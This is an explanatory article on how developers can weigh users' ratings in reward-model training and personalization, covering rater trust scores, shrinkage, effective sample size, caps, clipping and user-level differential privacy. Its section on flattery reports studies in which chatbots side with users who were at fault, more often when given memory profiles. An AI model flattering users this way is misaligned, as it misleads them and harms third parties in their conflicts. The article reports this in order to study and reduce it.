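Checking ratings against the truth is expensive, so a developer might check for consistency instead and drop people who contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that most people do. One participant in the PRISM dataset rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 at different times. The median participant's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they rated.

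Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters, using PluriHarms, a dataset in which people scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. They called a person inconsistent if their scores within a theme, such as privacy, varied a lot compared with random selections of that person's scores. They then repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful. When they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, the verdict changed on 17 prompts (18.6%).

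The filter also made the verdicts stricter, because the consistent half scored prompts about 13 points higher on average. The stricter verdicts aren't necessarily correct, because this measure can't distinguish careless raters from those who vary their scores because they see real differences between prompts on the same theme. Drawing only from the less consistent half reversed 11 verdicts, so restricting the pool to either half changes the results. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

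Consistency checks also need many ratings from each person. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per person, so in the running example a developer could check the heavy rater but none of the other 999. If the heavy rater passed, the developer would know that the rater's taste is stable, but not whether anyone else shares it.

Another option is to let the training program work out whom to trust. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each rater k a trust score αₖ, which multiplies the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula:

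P(rater k prefers A to B) = σ(αₖ × (r(A) − r(B))).

The program learns the trust scores and the reward model together. It follows raters with positive scores, largely ignores those with scores near zero, and reverses the ratings of those with negative scores. Reversal makes sense for someone who is reliably wrong, and the Nitzan-Paroush formula does it too, giving a rater with 10% accuracy a weight of −2.20. In a simulated walking task with 500 comparisons, the final score rose from 263 to 533 when Hosseini and colleagues replaced one of three random raters with one who systematically preferred the worse option.

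You can't tell from the ratings alone which side is right, though. Reversing every reward and every trust score leaves all the predictions unchanged, so in practice the larger side determines which goal the method learns. In simulations, the method learned the intended goal in all 200 runs when three raters were reliable and one opposed them, but never when one was reliable and three were opposed.

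On a question of values, the smaller side may just hold a minority view. Hosseini and colleagues warn that reversing a dissenter's ratings could then override valid preferences. This would be worse than ignoring them, since every vote the minority cast for one kind of answer would count as a vote for the opposite. A person who gives many ratings could make the problem worse. In the basic simulations each rater judged the same number of pairs, but the loss is a sum over ratings. A person who supplied two-thirds of them might alone determine which preferences the program treats as correct, and the program could then learn to reverse the ratings of everyone who disagreed. Where disagreement is legitimate, Bachmann and colleagues point to soft labels, which can record the share of raters who chose each answer instead of marking one answer as correct.

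### Sorting one complaint

Suppose a user gives a thumbs-down to a chatbot's answer about a new voter-ID law because the answer stated the wrong start date, was full of exclamation marks and called the law unfair. Over the next month the user gives 40 more thumbs-downs for the same reasons. The button doesn't record reasons, so the developer has to ask for them before deciding what the ratings should change.

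The start date is a matter of fact, so one complaint is enough reason to check the text of the law. If the user is right, the developer should correct the answer for everyone. The other 40 ratings help only if they lead staff to other answers with the same mistake. If the user's corrections usually prove accurate, staff might reasonably look at that person's next complaint sooner.

The exclamation marks are a matter of taste. Coyne leaves tone mainly to the developer, since no tone is objectively correct and the product is the developer's. But he accepts that raters may know things about customers' preferences that the designers don't. Forty-one ratings leave little doubt about what this user likes, which is useful if the developer can change the tone for that user alone. But the ratings are little more informative than one survey reply about what users in general like.

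Whether a chatbot should call a disputed law unfair depends on contested values, and Coyne recommends that developers seek binding public input on political controversies. The user, despite being right about the start date, has the same say in that decision as someone who has never rated a response.

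## Deciding whether feedback changes one person's settings or everyone's default

Pooled training can't remove the exclamation marks for the user who dislikes them and keep them for everyone else. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of two users who send the same prompt, one wanting a formal answer and the other a casual one. A reward model trained on both users' ratings scores the two answers about the same, which satisfies neither user.

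Personalization avoids this conflict, because each user can have the answer they like. But the developer then has to decide how far to trust a person's ratings when there are only a few, and which complaints should never change personal settings.

### Weighing one person's ratings against everyone's

Statisticians approach the first problem with a two-level model. People's typical preferences vary around a population mean μ, and each person's ratings vary around that person's typical preference, because of mood, the wording of a prompt or a slip of the finger. Rating j from person i is then

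yᵢⱼ = μ + bᵢ + eᵢⱼ,

where bᵢ is the distance between the person's typical preference and the mean, and eᵢⱼ is the noise in that one rating. Let B be the variance of bᵢ across people and W the variance of the noise. Two ratings from the same person share bᵢ but have separate noise, so the within-person correlation is

ρ = B / (B + W).

Suppose a person has given n ratings with an average of ȳ. Guessing that their typical preference equals μ gives an error with variance B. Guessing that it equals ȳ gives an error with variance W/n, since averaging n independent errors divides their variance by n. The most accurate combination weights each guess by the inverse of its variance, so the person's own ratings get the weight

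(n/W) / (n/W + 1/B) = n / (n + κ), where κ = W/B = (1 − ρ)/ρ,

and the population mean gets the rest. Statisticians call this pull toward the mean shrinkage. The constant κ is the number of ratings at which the person and the population count equally.

With ρ = 0.2, κ is 4. The table shows what happens if the population prefers 400-word answers on average, while one person's ratings suggest a preference for 150 words.

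| Ratings from this person | Weight on their own ratings | Estimated preferred length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 350 words |
| 4 | 0.50 | 275 words |
| 20 | 0.83 | 192 words |
| 100 | 0.96 | 160 words |

The heavy rater in the running example, with 2,000 ratings, would get a weight of 0.998, so their own taste would almost completely determine the length of their answers. They would still be one of the 1,000 people whose tastes make up μ, so the same ratings would affect anyone else's answers far less.

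The formula assumes that taste is stable and errors are independent. Forty ratings given in one angry evening are all affected by the same mood, so they reveal less about the person than forty ratings spread over a year. Someone may also want short answers about code and long ones about history. The developer then needs a separate estimate for each kind of task, and n should count only the ratings for that kind.

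### What personal ratings add in practice

The same idea works with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and comparisons, as well as with measurements of length. In *Personalize at Test Time*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026) predicted which of two generated images a person would choose. Their model scores each image on 50 visual dimensions, and each user's weights on those dimensions are a set of shared weights plus a personal deviation. Training penalizes large deviations, so the weights for a user with few ratings stay close to the shared ones.

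They tested this on 631 users of a public image dataset, holding back 50 choices per user. For users with 31 to 60 training pairs, shared weights predicted 69.3% of the held-back choices and personal weights predicted 77.1%. Across all groups of users, personal weights improved accuracy by 5.5 to 7.9 percentage points. For users with 21 to 60 pairs, estimating the shared and personal parts together was about one point more accurate than fixing the shared part first and then pulling each user's weights toward it.

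Results for text are less consistent. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) fitted a similar model to people's choices between chatbot answers in PRISM and Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries. On Community Alignment, deleting every personal deviation after training changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, and even users with at least 250 pairs gained nothing from their deviations. Deviations gave no reliable benefit on PRISM either. For new users, deviations fitted from five pairs each captured noise, making accuracy 1.2 points lower than with the shared part alone. The method did detect strong differences between simulated users with deliberately opposed tastes, where personal weights reached 91% accuracy, compared with 52% for shared weights.

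In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) reported that giving each user a personal mixture of shared reward functions improved predictions. Eldagla and colleagues also found that the released code for *LoRe* stored preferred answers as plain text and rejected ones as a bracketed list, so a model could identify the preferred answer by the absence of brackets. Once the formatting was fixed, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than that of a general reward model.

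Other experiments do report gains from very few ratings. The method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), which also mixes shared reward functions, needed five ratings from a new user to beat a standard reward model. In *P-GenRM* (2026), accuracy rose from 59.8% with one preference pair per user to 72.7% with three, and a fourth pair added nothing.

The choice of test probably explains much of the disagreement. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) defines the better answer as the one that fits the user's stated needs. General reward models chose it 70–75% of the time without knowing anything about the user, because many personal wishes overlap with ordinary good sense. A judge given the user's criteria chose it 98–99% of the time, so more than 20 percentage points of accuracy on this test depend on knowing the person. Ordinary comparisons of chatbot answers may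 depend mostly on which answer is better for nearly everyone, in which case ρ in the two-level model would be close to zero. At ρ = 0.01, κ is 99 and 15 ratings get a weight of 0.13. A developer can estimate ρ separately for length, tone or any other quality, and shrinkage will keep personal settings near the default wherever people hardly differ.

### From stored notes to personal adapters

In the simplest form of personalization, the product stores a setting or a short profile of the user and adds it to each prompt, without changing the model's weights. An explicit instruction such as "no exclamation marks" can replace dozens of ratings, and a developer can let the user read and delete it.

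Personal reward models are more elaborate. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) describes training a separate model for each user, which requires a lot of data per person, and training a single model that takes the user's identity as an input. A third approach uses adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model. *CoPL* (2025) builds a reward model with one adapter shared by all users and several others mixed in proportions that depend on the user.

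A developer can also give each user an adapter for the main model, which raises the question of what to do with everyone else's data. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, treated texts the user had written as thumbs-ups and texts by other people as implied thumbs-downs, so that the adapter would learn what sets this user apart. Done naively, this backfires. Other people also write clear sentences and sensible headlines, and the training punishes the model for those too. Ma and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of the overlap:

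loss = L(own, liked) + 1/(1 − α) × max(0, L(others, disliked) − α × L(own, disliked)).

Here L(own, liked) is the loss from treating the user's own texts as liked, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The coefficient α, between 0 and 1, is an estimate of how much the user's preferences overlap with other people's. It should be lower for users with unusual habits than for typical users.

The test was to write as the user would have, scored by word overlap with the user's real text. On reviews, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.287 without personalization and 0.256 with a summarized profile in its prompt. An adapter trained only on the user's own texts scored 0.319. Adding other people's texts as plain thumbs-downs lowered that to 0.298 with KTO, the training method in Hillel and colleagues' experiments, while the corrected version scored 0.353. On all five writing tasks, the corrected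 version did best, and the plain thumbs-down versions did worse than the adapter trained only on the user's texts.

There is usually far more data from other users than from one person, but using more of it didn't always help. Ma and colleagues normally drew only as many texts from others as the user had written. When they kept less than half of the user's history, drawing one and a half times as many gave worse results, and the larger amount helped only with a longer history. They also had to track the average scores of the two groups separately. Otherwise the larger group shifted the dividing line between liked and disliked, and with a short history the model could do worse than the user's own adapter. Unlike shrinkage, which pulls a model toward the population, their method pushes it away, but training starts from an adapter that has already learned the task from other people. With either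 method, a person needs enough data of their own before the model should depart far from the default.

### Where each complaint should go

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that some of its rules are easier to override than others. Tone and style can shift implicitly, without an instruction from the user. Truthfulness and objectivity change only on explicit instruction, because they "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". Neither users nor the companies that build on the model can override the hard safety rules. If ratings count as implicit signals, 200 thumbs-downs could shorten the answers a person gets but couldn't stop the model from correcting that person's false beliefs.

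OpenAI announced a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version drops most of the detailed style rules so that style can follow users' preferences more closely (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*). It also explains how memories and past conversations should inform a model's understanding of what someone wants (Newsroom America, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude contains hard constraints, including a ban on meaningful help with bioweapons attacks (Fortune, 2026).

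These rules, and the distinction between facts, tastes and contested values, suggest a procedure. Staff, or a program that sorts feedback, would first split any message that raises several matters, then apply the following questions to each part in order.

| Question | If yes, what changes | What more ratings from the same person add |
|---|---|---|
| Would the change loosen a safety limit? | Neither the person's settings nor the default | Nothing |
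| Can staff reproduce an error and confirm it? | The shared model | Only new cases of the error |
| Does it concern a value on which users disagree? | The default, if a collective process decides so | Nothing |
| Is it a matter of taste? | The person's settings | Weight n/(n + κ) on their own taste |

Staff should try to reproduce an error by running the prompt without the user's memory and settings. If the error disappears, something in the stored profile probably caused it, and the repair belongs there. The model may also have done what the developer intended. OpenAI argues that a public specification helps people tell intended behavior from bugs. An answer that breaks the published rules needs fixing even if only one person complained. If the answer follows the rules, the question is whether the rule is right.

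Rules on contested values need input from a wider group than the people who happened to complain. After withdrawing an overly flattering update in 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it was exploring ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's defaults. A user who wants answers from a particular point of view can still ask for them, since OpenAI allows explicit instructions on viewpoint within its safety limits. The default for everyone else stays the same until the broader feedback process changes it.

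Complaints about refusals need care. A user who complains that the model refused a dangerous request is asking the developer to loosen a limit, and the developer shouldn't do that however many thumbs-downs the user gives. But if the model refused to explain how to clean an oven, it may have applied the limit wrongly, and staff can check that.

When a user gives thumbs-downs without explanation, the product can ask for a reason, perhaps after the third one on similar answers. Some users press the button because the answer contradicted them, so the product shouldn't treat every unexplained rating as taste, even though treating ratings that way would limit the effect of a mistake to one person.

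### Flattery and the other costs of a personal model

A model that adapts to its user may also agree with them too readily. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 students, who made an average of 90 queries each. They gave five models ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit posts in which other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user was at fault.

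Without any personal context, the rate ranged from 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Adding a memory profile distilled from the student's chats raised it by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. The full chat history raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points, respectively. The profile came with an instruction to personalize, which may account for part of the difference. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either, and Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable even after long conversations that had nothing to do with the user.

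In a larger experiment at Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of personal content from that of context length. For *From Preference Data to Personalization*, they wrote 3,298 messages from invented people and counted how often 14 models failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the sender directly before the message raised that rate by 7 points on average. The rate rose for all 14 models, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long stretch of unrelated science and coding questions lowered the rate by 1.5 points. When such a stretch came between the sender's profile and the message, the rate was still 2.4 points higher than with no context.

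Invented profiles can't show how often this happens in real use, and neither group tested the newest models. The wide spread between models suggests that developers can largely avoid the effect, but the average doesn't show who is most at risk. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also examined three public datasets of human choices and found only a weak general preference for agreeable answers. In the dataset with the strongest preference, the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%. The preference was stronger where users showed little openness to disagreement. If one of these users gives every correction a bad rating, other people's ratings dilute theirs in the shared default. Almost nothing dilutes them in a personal model, where a hundred such ratings get a weight of 0.96 at ρ = 0.2. The formula estimates what a person likes,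 so it is unsuitable for questions about whether that person is right.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a product could leave out a user's profile, or summarize it differently, when a task calls for correction. Storing style preferences separately would make this easier, and a user who wants short, informal answers could then get corrections in that style.

Personalization can also narrow the range of views a person encounters. Jain and colleagues had two models explain policies on ten political topics, with and without a student's chat history, and asked the students how closely each explanation matched their own politics. The history made no significant difference overall, but when the model had correctly inferred a student's views, the match was closer by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. People who rate and chat a lot give the model more to infer from, so they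 may be the most affected.

The same inference is a privacy problem. GPT 4.1 Mini described the politics of 71% of the students at least somewhat accurately, although they had mostly used it for practical tasks. Bai and colleagues warn that a learned list of preference weights may also reveal sensitive information. Pooled training can discard raters' names, but personalization has to keep them or some equivalent. Such a list can be as short as 50 numbers, so a product could store it on the user's device. Ma and colleagues' method makes that harder because it needs central access to other people's raw histories.

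A personal setting changes only one user's answers, but those answers can affect other people. The conflicts in Jain and colleagues' test all involved someone else, such as a friend who expected a warmer reaction to their news. If the model assures the user that they did nothing wrong, the friend is also worse off but can't rate the answer. The model can still use the tone the user prefers, but the user's profile and past ratings shouldn't influence its judgement of who was at fault.

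## Choosing how influence grows with the number of ratings

A person's ratings can almost completely shape their own settings without affecting anyone else. In the shared default, giving one person more weight leaves less for others, so the developer has to choose a function f(n) that turns a person's n ratings into influence.

### What another rating adds

Suppose the developer treats ratings as evidence of what users in general prefer. In the two-level model behind personal settings, B is the variance between people and W the noise in each rating. If we use the average of one person's n ratings to estimate the population mean μ, the error has variance

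B + W/n.

Further ratings reduce W/n but leave B as it was.

One rating from each of m different people would give an average whose error has variance (B + W)/m. Setting the two variances equal and substituting ρ = B/(B + W) gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Statisticians call m the effective sample size. If m strangers each gave one rating, we would learn as much about the population as we do from this person's n ratings. At ρ = 0.2, 10 ratings are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones and 100 are equivalent to 4.8, and the total never exceeds 5 (1/ρ). The second rating adds 0.67 of an independent rating, the tenth adds 0.11 and the hundredth adds 0.002.

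Cummings, Feldman and colleagues (2023), in *Mean Estimation with User-level Privacy under Data Heterogeneity*, use the same variance formula for yes-or-no data, such as whether people accept a phone keyboard's suggestions. To estimate the population mean as accurately as possible, they weight each person's average by the inverse of its variance, which makes the weight proportional to m. They also point out that pooling a limited number of ratings from each person and averaging them is about as accurate. Capping each person at 1/ρ ratings gives a weight within a factor of two of m, so a developer who finds the formula awkward can use a cap instead.

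The curve has a longer history in psychological testing, where it is called the Spearman-Brown formula. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses it to calculate how much adding questions improves a test's reliability. The reliability is nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), or ρ times the effective sample size. It also equals n/(n + κ), the weight of a person's own ratings in their personal settings. The heavy rater's 2,000 ratings bring that weight almost to 1, but in the default they count for slightly less than one rating from each of five strangers.

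### Five rules on the same ratings

The table applies five rules to the running example, in which 999 people give two ratings each and one gives 2,000. The last column gives the effective sample size of everybody's ratings together,

(Σᵢ f(nᵢ))² / Σᵢ (f(nᵢ)² / mᵢ),

where mᵢ is the effective sample size of the ratings that the rule takes from person i. It assumes that ρ is 0.2 and that the heavy rater is an ordinary draw from the population.

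| Rule | f(n) | Heavy rater's share of influence | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (pooled training) | n | 50% | 20 |
| Square root | √n | 3.1% | 1,328 |
| Cap of 10 ratings | min(n, 10) | 0.5% | 1,662 |
| Correlation formula | n / (1 + 0.2(n − 1)) | 0.30% | 1,670 |
| Equal weight per person | 1 | 0.1% | 1,668 |

Pooled training, which counts every rating equally, does badly when one person supplies half of the ratings. From 3,998 ratings, it extracts only as much information about the population as 20 different people could provide with one rating each. Deleting the heavy rater's data would raise this to the equivalent of 1,665 people.

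The square root removes most of the damage, but it doesn't cap one person's influence. If the heavy rater gave 20,000 ratings instead of 2,000, their share would rise from 3.1% to 9.1%. Under the last three rules in the table, their share would hardly change.

A cap of 10 discards 1,990 of the heavy rater's ratings and counts the remaining 10 as if ten different people had given them. The heavy rater therefore gets five times the weight of an occasional rater, compared with three times under the correlation formula. The formula uses every rating at reduced weight, but the developer has to estimate ρ first.

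Equal weighting ignores how reliable each person's average is, so one careless rating from someone who never returns counts as much as 100 careful ratings from someone else. In the running example this does almost no harm, because nearly everyone gives the same number of ratings. If half of 1,000 people gave one rating each and the other half gave 100 each, equal weights would give an effective sample size of 1,656, compared with 2,904 under the correlation formula.

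The correlation formula gives linear weighting, f(n) = n, when ρ = 0 and a person's ratings are as independent as those of strangers. It gives equal weighting, f(n) = 1, when ρ = 1 and every rating after the first is a repeat. The value 0.2 is only an illustration, and published evidence on the true figure is thin. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that nobody has directly measured the related correlation between different annotators who share working conditions. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) provides indirect evidence that one person's judgements aren't independent. Its statistical tests needed more ratings to reach a significant result when they accounted for each rater's behaviour across items.

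A developer can estimate ρ from its own logs. Cummings and colleagues do something similar, using the people with the most data to measure how much individuals differ and the people with the least to get a first estimate of the mean. If ρ were 0.01, as it might be where people hardly disagree, the formula would give the heavy rater 4.6% of the influence. That would be harmless if the heavy rater were a typical user, but ρ is an average over everybody, and a low average doesn't rule out one person with very different tastes or a wish to cause trouble. A low estimate of ρ therefore doesn't justify removing the limit entirely.

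### One person, many questions

The ceiling of five applies to a single question. Someone who gives 10 ratings on each of 200 unrelated questions contributes the equivalent of 3.6 independent ratings per question, or 714 in total. If all 2,000 ratings concerned the same question, they would count as five. A developer can therefore apply f(n) separately to each subject, so that rating hundreds of answers about cooking doesn't reduce the weight of a person's first rating on tax.

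People's scores on practical tests depend heavily on which tasks they get, so a dependable score requires many tasks, according to research reviewed in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*. People's reliability as raters seems to depend similarly on what they are rating. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that the inconsistency of people's ratings of harmful prompts varied more between themes than between people.

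However, some tastes cut across subjects. The heavy rater likes short answers about everything, and 200 subjects don't turn that into 200 opinions about length. We can allow for this by splitting B into G, the variance of people's general tastes, and H, the variance of tastes that are specific to a subject. If a person spreads n ratings evenly over t subjects, their average has variance

G + H/t + W/n.

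If G is 0.05, H is 0.15 and W is 0.80, two ratings from one person have a correlation of 0.2 when they concern the same subject and 0.05 when they don't. A hundred ratings on one subject are worth 4.8 independent ones, as before. A hundred ratings spread over 20 subjects are worth 15.3 as evidence about general tastes. The ceiling is now 20, because G doesn't shrink no matter how many subjects the person rates.

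A developer that limits influence only by subject would miss this kind of preference. Each person's total influence would also depend on how finely the developer divided the subjects, since splitting "programming" into 50 languages gives a programmer 50 allowances. Adding an overall limit per person deals with both problems.

### When frequent raters want something different

The correlation formula makes the estimate as precise as possible, assuming that how much people rate is unrelated to what they like. Cummings and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption won't always hold. It probably fails often with chatbots. People who use one all day for programming may well want terser answers than people who ask it for advice once a month.

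Suppose 100 frequent raters give 100 ratings each and choose the shorter answer 80% of the time, while 900 occasional raters give two each and choose it 30% of the time. The average across people is 35%, and only giving each person equal weight produces that estimate. Pooling all the ratings gives 72%, weighting each person by the square root of their number of ratings gives 52%, capping each person at 10 ratings gives 48%, and the correlation formula gives 42%.

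The formula's advantage in precision is tiny by comparison. With ρ at 0.2, the standard error is about 1.07 percentage points with the formula and 1.13 with equal weights. The developer would accept a systematic error of seven points to reduce the standard error by 0.06. Having more users makes the trade worse, since the random error shrinks while the systematic error stays the same.

Equal weights don't account for people who never rate. If another 9,000 users gave no ratings and would choose the shorter answer 20% of the time, the true figure for all 10,000 would be 21.5%, but the estimate would still be 35%. Correcting this requires census-based population weights like those of Sana and colleagues, which work only if the people who rate resemble those in their group who don't.

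For a product with millions of users, equal weights should therefore work better than the correlation formula on most matters of taste. The formula is more useful when ratings are scarce, such as on a specialist subject with 30 raters, because random error is then large enough to matter.

### Building the limit

The simplest way to limit one person's influence is to sample a fixed number of examples from each person. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a network that learned from people's viewing histories to pick a few hundred candidate videos for each user. YouTube's engineers generated the same number of training examples for every user, which weighted users about equally in the loss and kept the most active viewers from dominating what the network learned. They found that this improved the product's live metrics. A second network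 ranked the candidates, and its training still weighted each clicked video by how long the person had watched it.

Sampling discards less data than it may seem to. If a developer draws a new random 10 of the heavy rater's ratings for each pass through the data, it will use most of them after enough passes, while the person's weight in each pass stays the same. Random selection also keeps people from choosing which of their ratings count.

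Reweighting each rating by f(n)/n keeps all the data in every pass. Under a cap of 10, each of the heavy rater's ratings has a weight of 0.005, and each of the others' ratings has a weight of 1. This takes one extra line of code, but it can waste computation. Training programs process data in small random batches, and half of every batch would be the heavy rater's ratings, which hardly count. Drawing people at random first, and then a few ratings from each, avoids this waste.

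Neither sampling nor reweighting limits how much a single rating can change the model, so a person with unusual tastes can have a large effect even when their ratings have ordinary weight. Clipping addresses this by directly limiting how much the model changes.

McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, combined a capped weight with clipping to train a model that predicts the next word someone will type on a phone. Their weight for person k, who has nₖ examples, is

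wₖ = min(nₖ/ŵ, 1),

where ŵ is the cap. It rises in a straight line until the person reaches ŵ examples and then stays flat. With ŵ = 10, the occasional raters in the running example would each get a weight of 0.2 and the heavy rater 1, which gives the heavy rater the same 0.5% share as the cap in the table.

In each round, the program picks people at random and computes the update Δ that each one's data would make to the model. It then shortens any update that is longer than a limit S:

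clipped Δ = Δ × min(1, S / length of Δ).

If S is 10, the program multiplies an update of length 40 by 0.25 and leaves one of length 6 alone. Clipping changes how far a person's update moves the model but not the direction. The program then averages the clipped updates, using the weights wₖ, and applies the result to the shared model.

If the program averages a person's ratings before clipping, clipping also reduces the influence of repetitive feedback more than that of varied feedback. Suppose 64 ratings each produce a push of length 1. If they all point the same way, their average also has length 1, but if they point in unrelated directions, it has length 1/8. A limit of ½ would halve the first average and leave the second unchanged. Clipping should therefore weaken attacks like the one Hillel and colleagues simulated, although it wouldn't stop them on a subject that nobody else rates.

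McMahan and colleagues note that clipping introduces bias, and that the clipping limit S would ideally be large enough to leave nearly all updates unchanged. A specialist who is right when everyone else is wrong also produces long updates, which clipping would shrink. Confirmed corrections of fact should therefore reach the model by another route, such as through staff who check them, rather than depend on how far one person's ratings can shift it.

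### A guarantee about the trained model

Clipping limits one person's effect on each training step, but training consists of thousands of steps, and a small difference early on can change everything that follows. McMahan and colleagues also added random noise to every averaged update, which gives the finished model a guarantee called user-level differential privacy. Researchers developed differential privacy to stop people from working out whose data a model had learned from, and the user-level version covers everything one person has contributed.

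Let D be a dataset and D′ the same dataset without one person's ratings. Training has user-level differential privacy if, for any set S of possible models,

Pr(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ,

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. Here δ is a tiny allowance for failure and ε sets the strength of the guarantee. If ε is 0.1 and the new model has a 10% chance of preferring short answers without the heavy rater, their ratings can raise that chance to about 11% at most. It makes no difference whether they give two ratings or two million, or how unusual their tastes are.

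The guarantees that researchers accept for privacy are often much weaker than this. With data from 763,430 people, McMahan and colleagues matched the accuracy of ordinary training, about 17.5% of next words, at ε = 4.6. They needed roughly 60 times as much computation, mainly because each round averaged 5,000 people's updates instead of 100. But e^4.6 is about 100, so the guarantee would allow one person to multiply the chance of an outcome by about 100, from 1% to near certainty. They calculated that ε would fall to 1.2 with 100 million people, which would lower that factor to about three. These are upper limits, and one person's actual effect among 763,430 is probably far smaller. Even so, a developer who wants a formal bound on influence should choose a smaller ε than privacy researchers usually accept.

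The developer also has to make sure that the privacy guarantee covers each person, not just each rating. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, point out that most work on private language models has treated each text as the unit of privacy. A guarantee of ε per rating can weaken to nε for someone with n ratings, which gives heavy raters the advantage the developer wants to remove. The tools are becoming easier to use. McKenna, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, cover auditing and deploying privately tuned models in the cloud.

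*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways to obtain the guarantee for a language model with 350 million parameters. The first puts at most a fixed number of examples from each person into a common pool and clips the update from each example. The second draws people at random, averages the updates from some of each person's examples and clips that average. On posts from the programming site Stack Overflow, the second method did at least as well as the first in every setting, and its advantage was largest when the guarantee was strict or the computing budget was large.

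Charles and colleagues also found that, with a fixed number of examples per training step and ε at 4, it was better to include more people, up to 512, before taking a second example from anyone. Earlier work had used 256 examples from each of 1,000 people. Charles and colleagues got a lower loss with 64 examples from each of 4,096 people, using about the same amount of computation.

Most of this research uses ordinary text, but Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, studied preference ratings. A common way to protect a rating is to reverse it at random with some probability. If someone gives m ratings and the guarantee has to cover all of them, each one can keep its true value only with probability

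e^(ε/m) / (1 + e^(ε/m)).

At ε = 3, the chance that a label is left unflipped is 95% if a person gives one rating, 57% if they give ten and 50.04% if they give 2,000, which makes the labels almost random. With this kind of label flipping, more ratings per person make the reward model worse. Zhang and colleagues instead average the updates from each person's ratings, remove outliers and add noise to the result. Their bound on the error falls as people rate more, and their method beat other user-level methods on tests of sentiment and summarization.

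Their theory assumes that everyone shares one reward function, so B is zero in the two-level model and one person's influence can grow without limit as they add ratings. Where tastes differ, removing outliers could also remove a minority's ratings. Chua and colleagues tested an earlier algorithm that also discards outliers, and concluded that its assumptions may be too restrictive for real data.

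### Where to set the cap

Any method that limits the number of ratings needs a value for the cap. In *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy*, Amin, Kulesza and Vassilvitskii (2024) describe the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance. A low cap biases the result by discarding data from the most active people, which may be unusual or interesting. A high cap keeps that data, but noise large enough to hide the heaviest contributor also obscures the signal from everyone else.

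Chua and colleagues' experiments show the trade-off. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on emails from the energy company Enron. The median sender had written two emails, the average was 13, and the most prolific sender had written 5,049. The table gives the model's perplexity for different caps on emails per sender. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts new text, so lower is better.

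| Strength of guarantee | Cap of 2 | Cap of 5 | Cap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (ε = 1) | 35.67 | 34.26 | 35.23 |
| Looser (ε = 8) | 30.13 | 28.74 | 28.51 |
| No noise | 23.00 | 19.88 | 19.53 |

With a strict guarantee, a cap of 5 emails did best, because the extra noise at 10 outweighed the extra data. Without noise, raising the cap from 2 to 5 improved perplexity by 3.1, but raising it from 5 to 10 improved it by only 0.35. These quickly diminishing returns are what we would expect from saturation, although emails contain much more information than ratings and the experiment didn't measure ρ.

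The choice of which emails to keep also mattered slightly. Keeping each sender's longest emails gave a perplexity of 28.23 at ε = 8, compared with 28.51 for a random choice. On a second dataset, of book summaries, no selection method was consistently best.

Developers can rarely train a large model several times to find the best cap. For the method that pools examples, Ganesh and Charles (2025), in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, recommend setting the cap at the median number of examples per person. In the experiments by Charles and colleagues, the best caps were about 128 for Stack Overflow and 16 for a set of news articles grouped by website, both very close to the median. In the running example the median is two, so the rule would give every person the same weight.

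The median also suits a feedback system because a heavy rater can't raise it by rating more, whereas a cap set at the average would rise with every extra rating. But a median of 128 would be a generous allowance for ratings on a single question, where the correlation formula has a ceiling of 5 at ρ = 0.2. The rule comes from tests of how well models predict text, so the same number may not be right for opinions.

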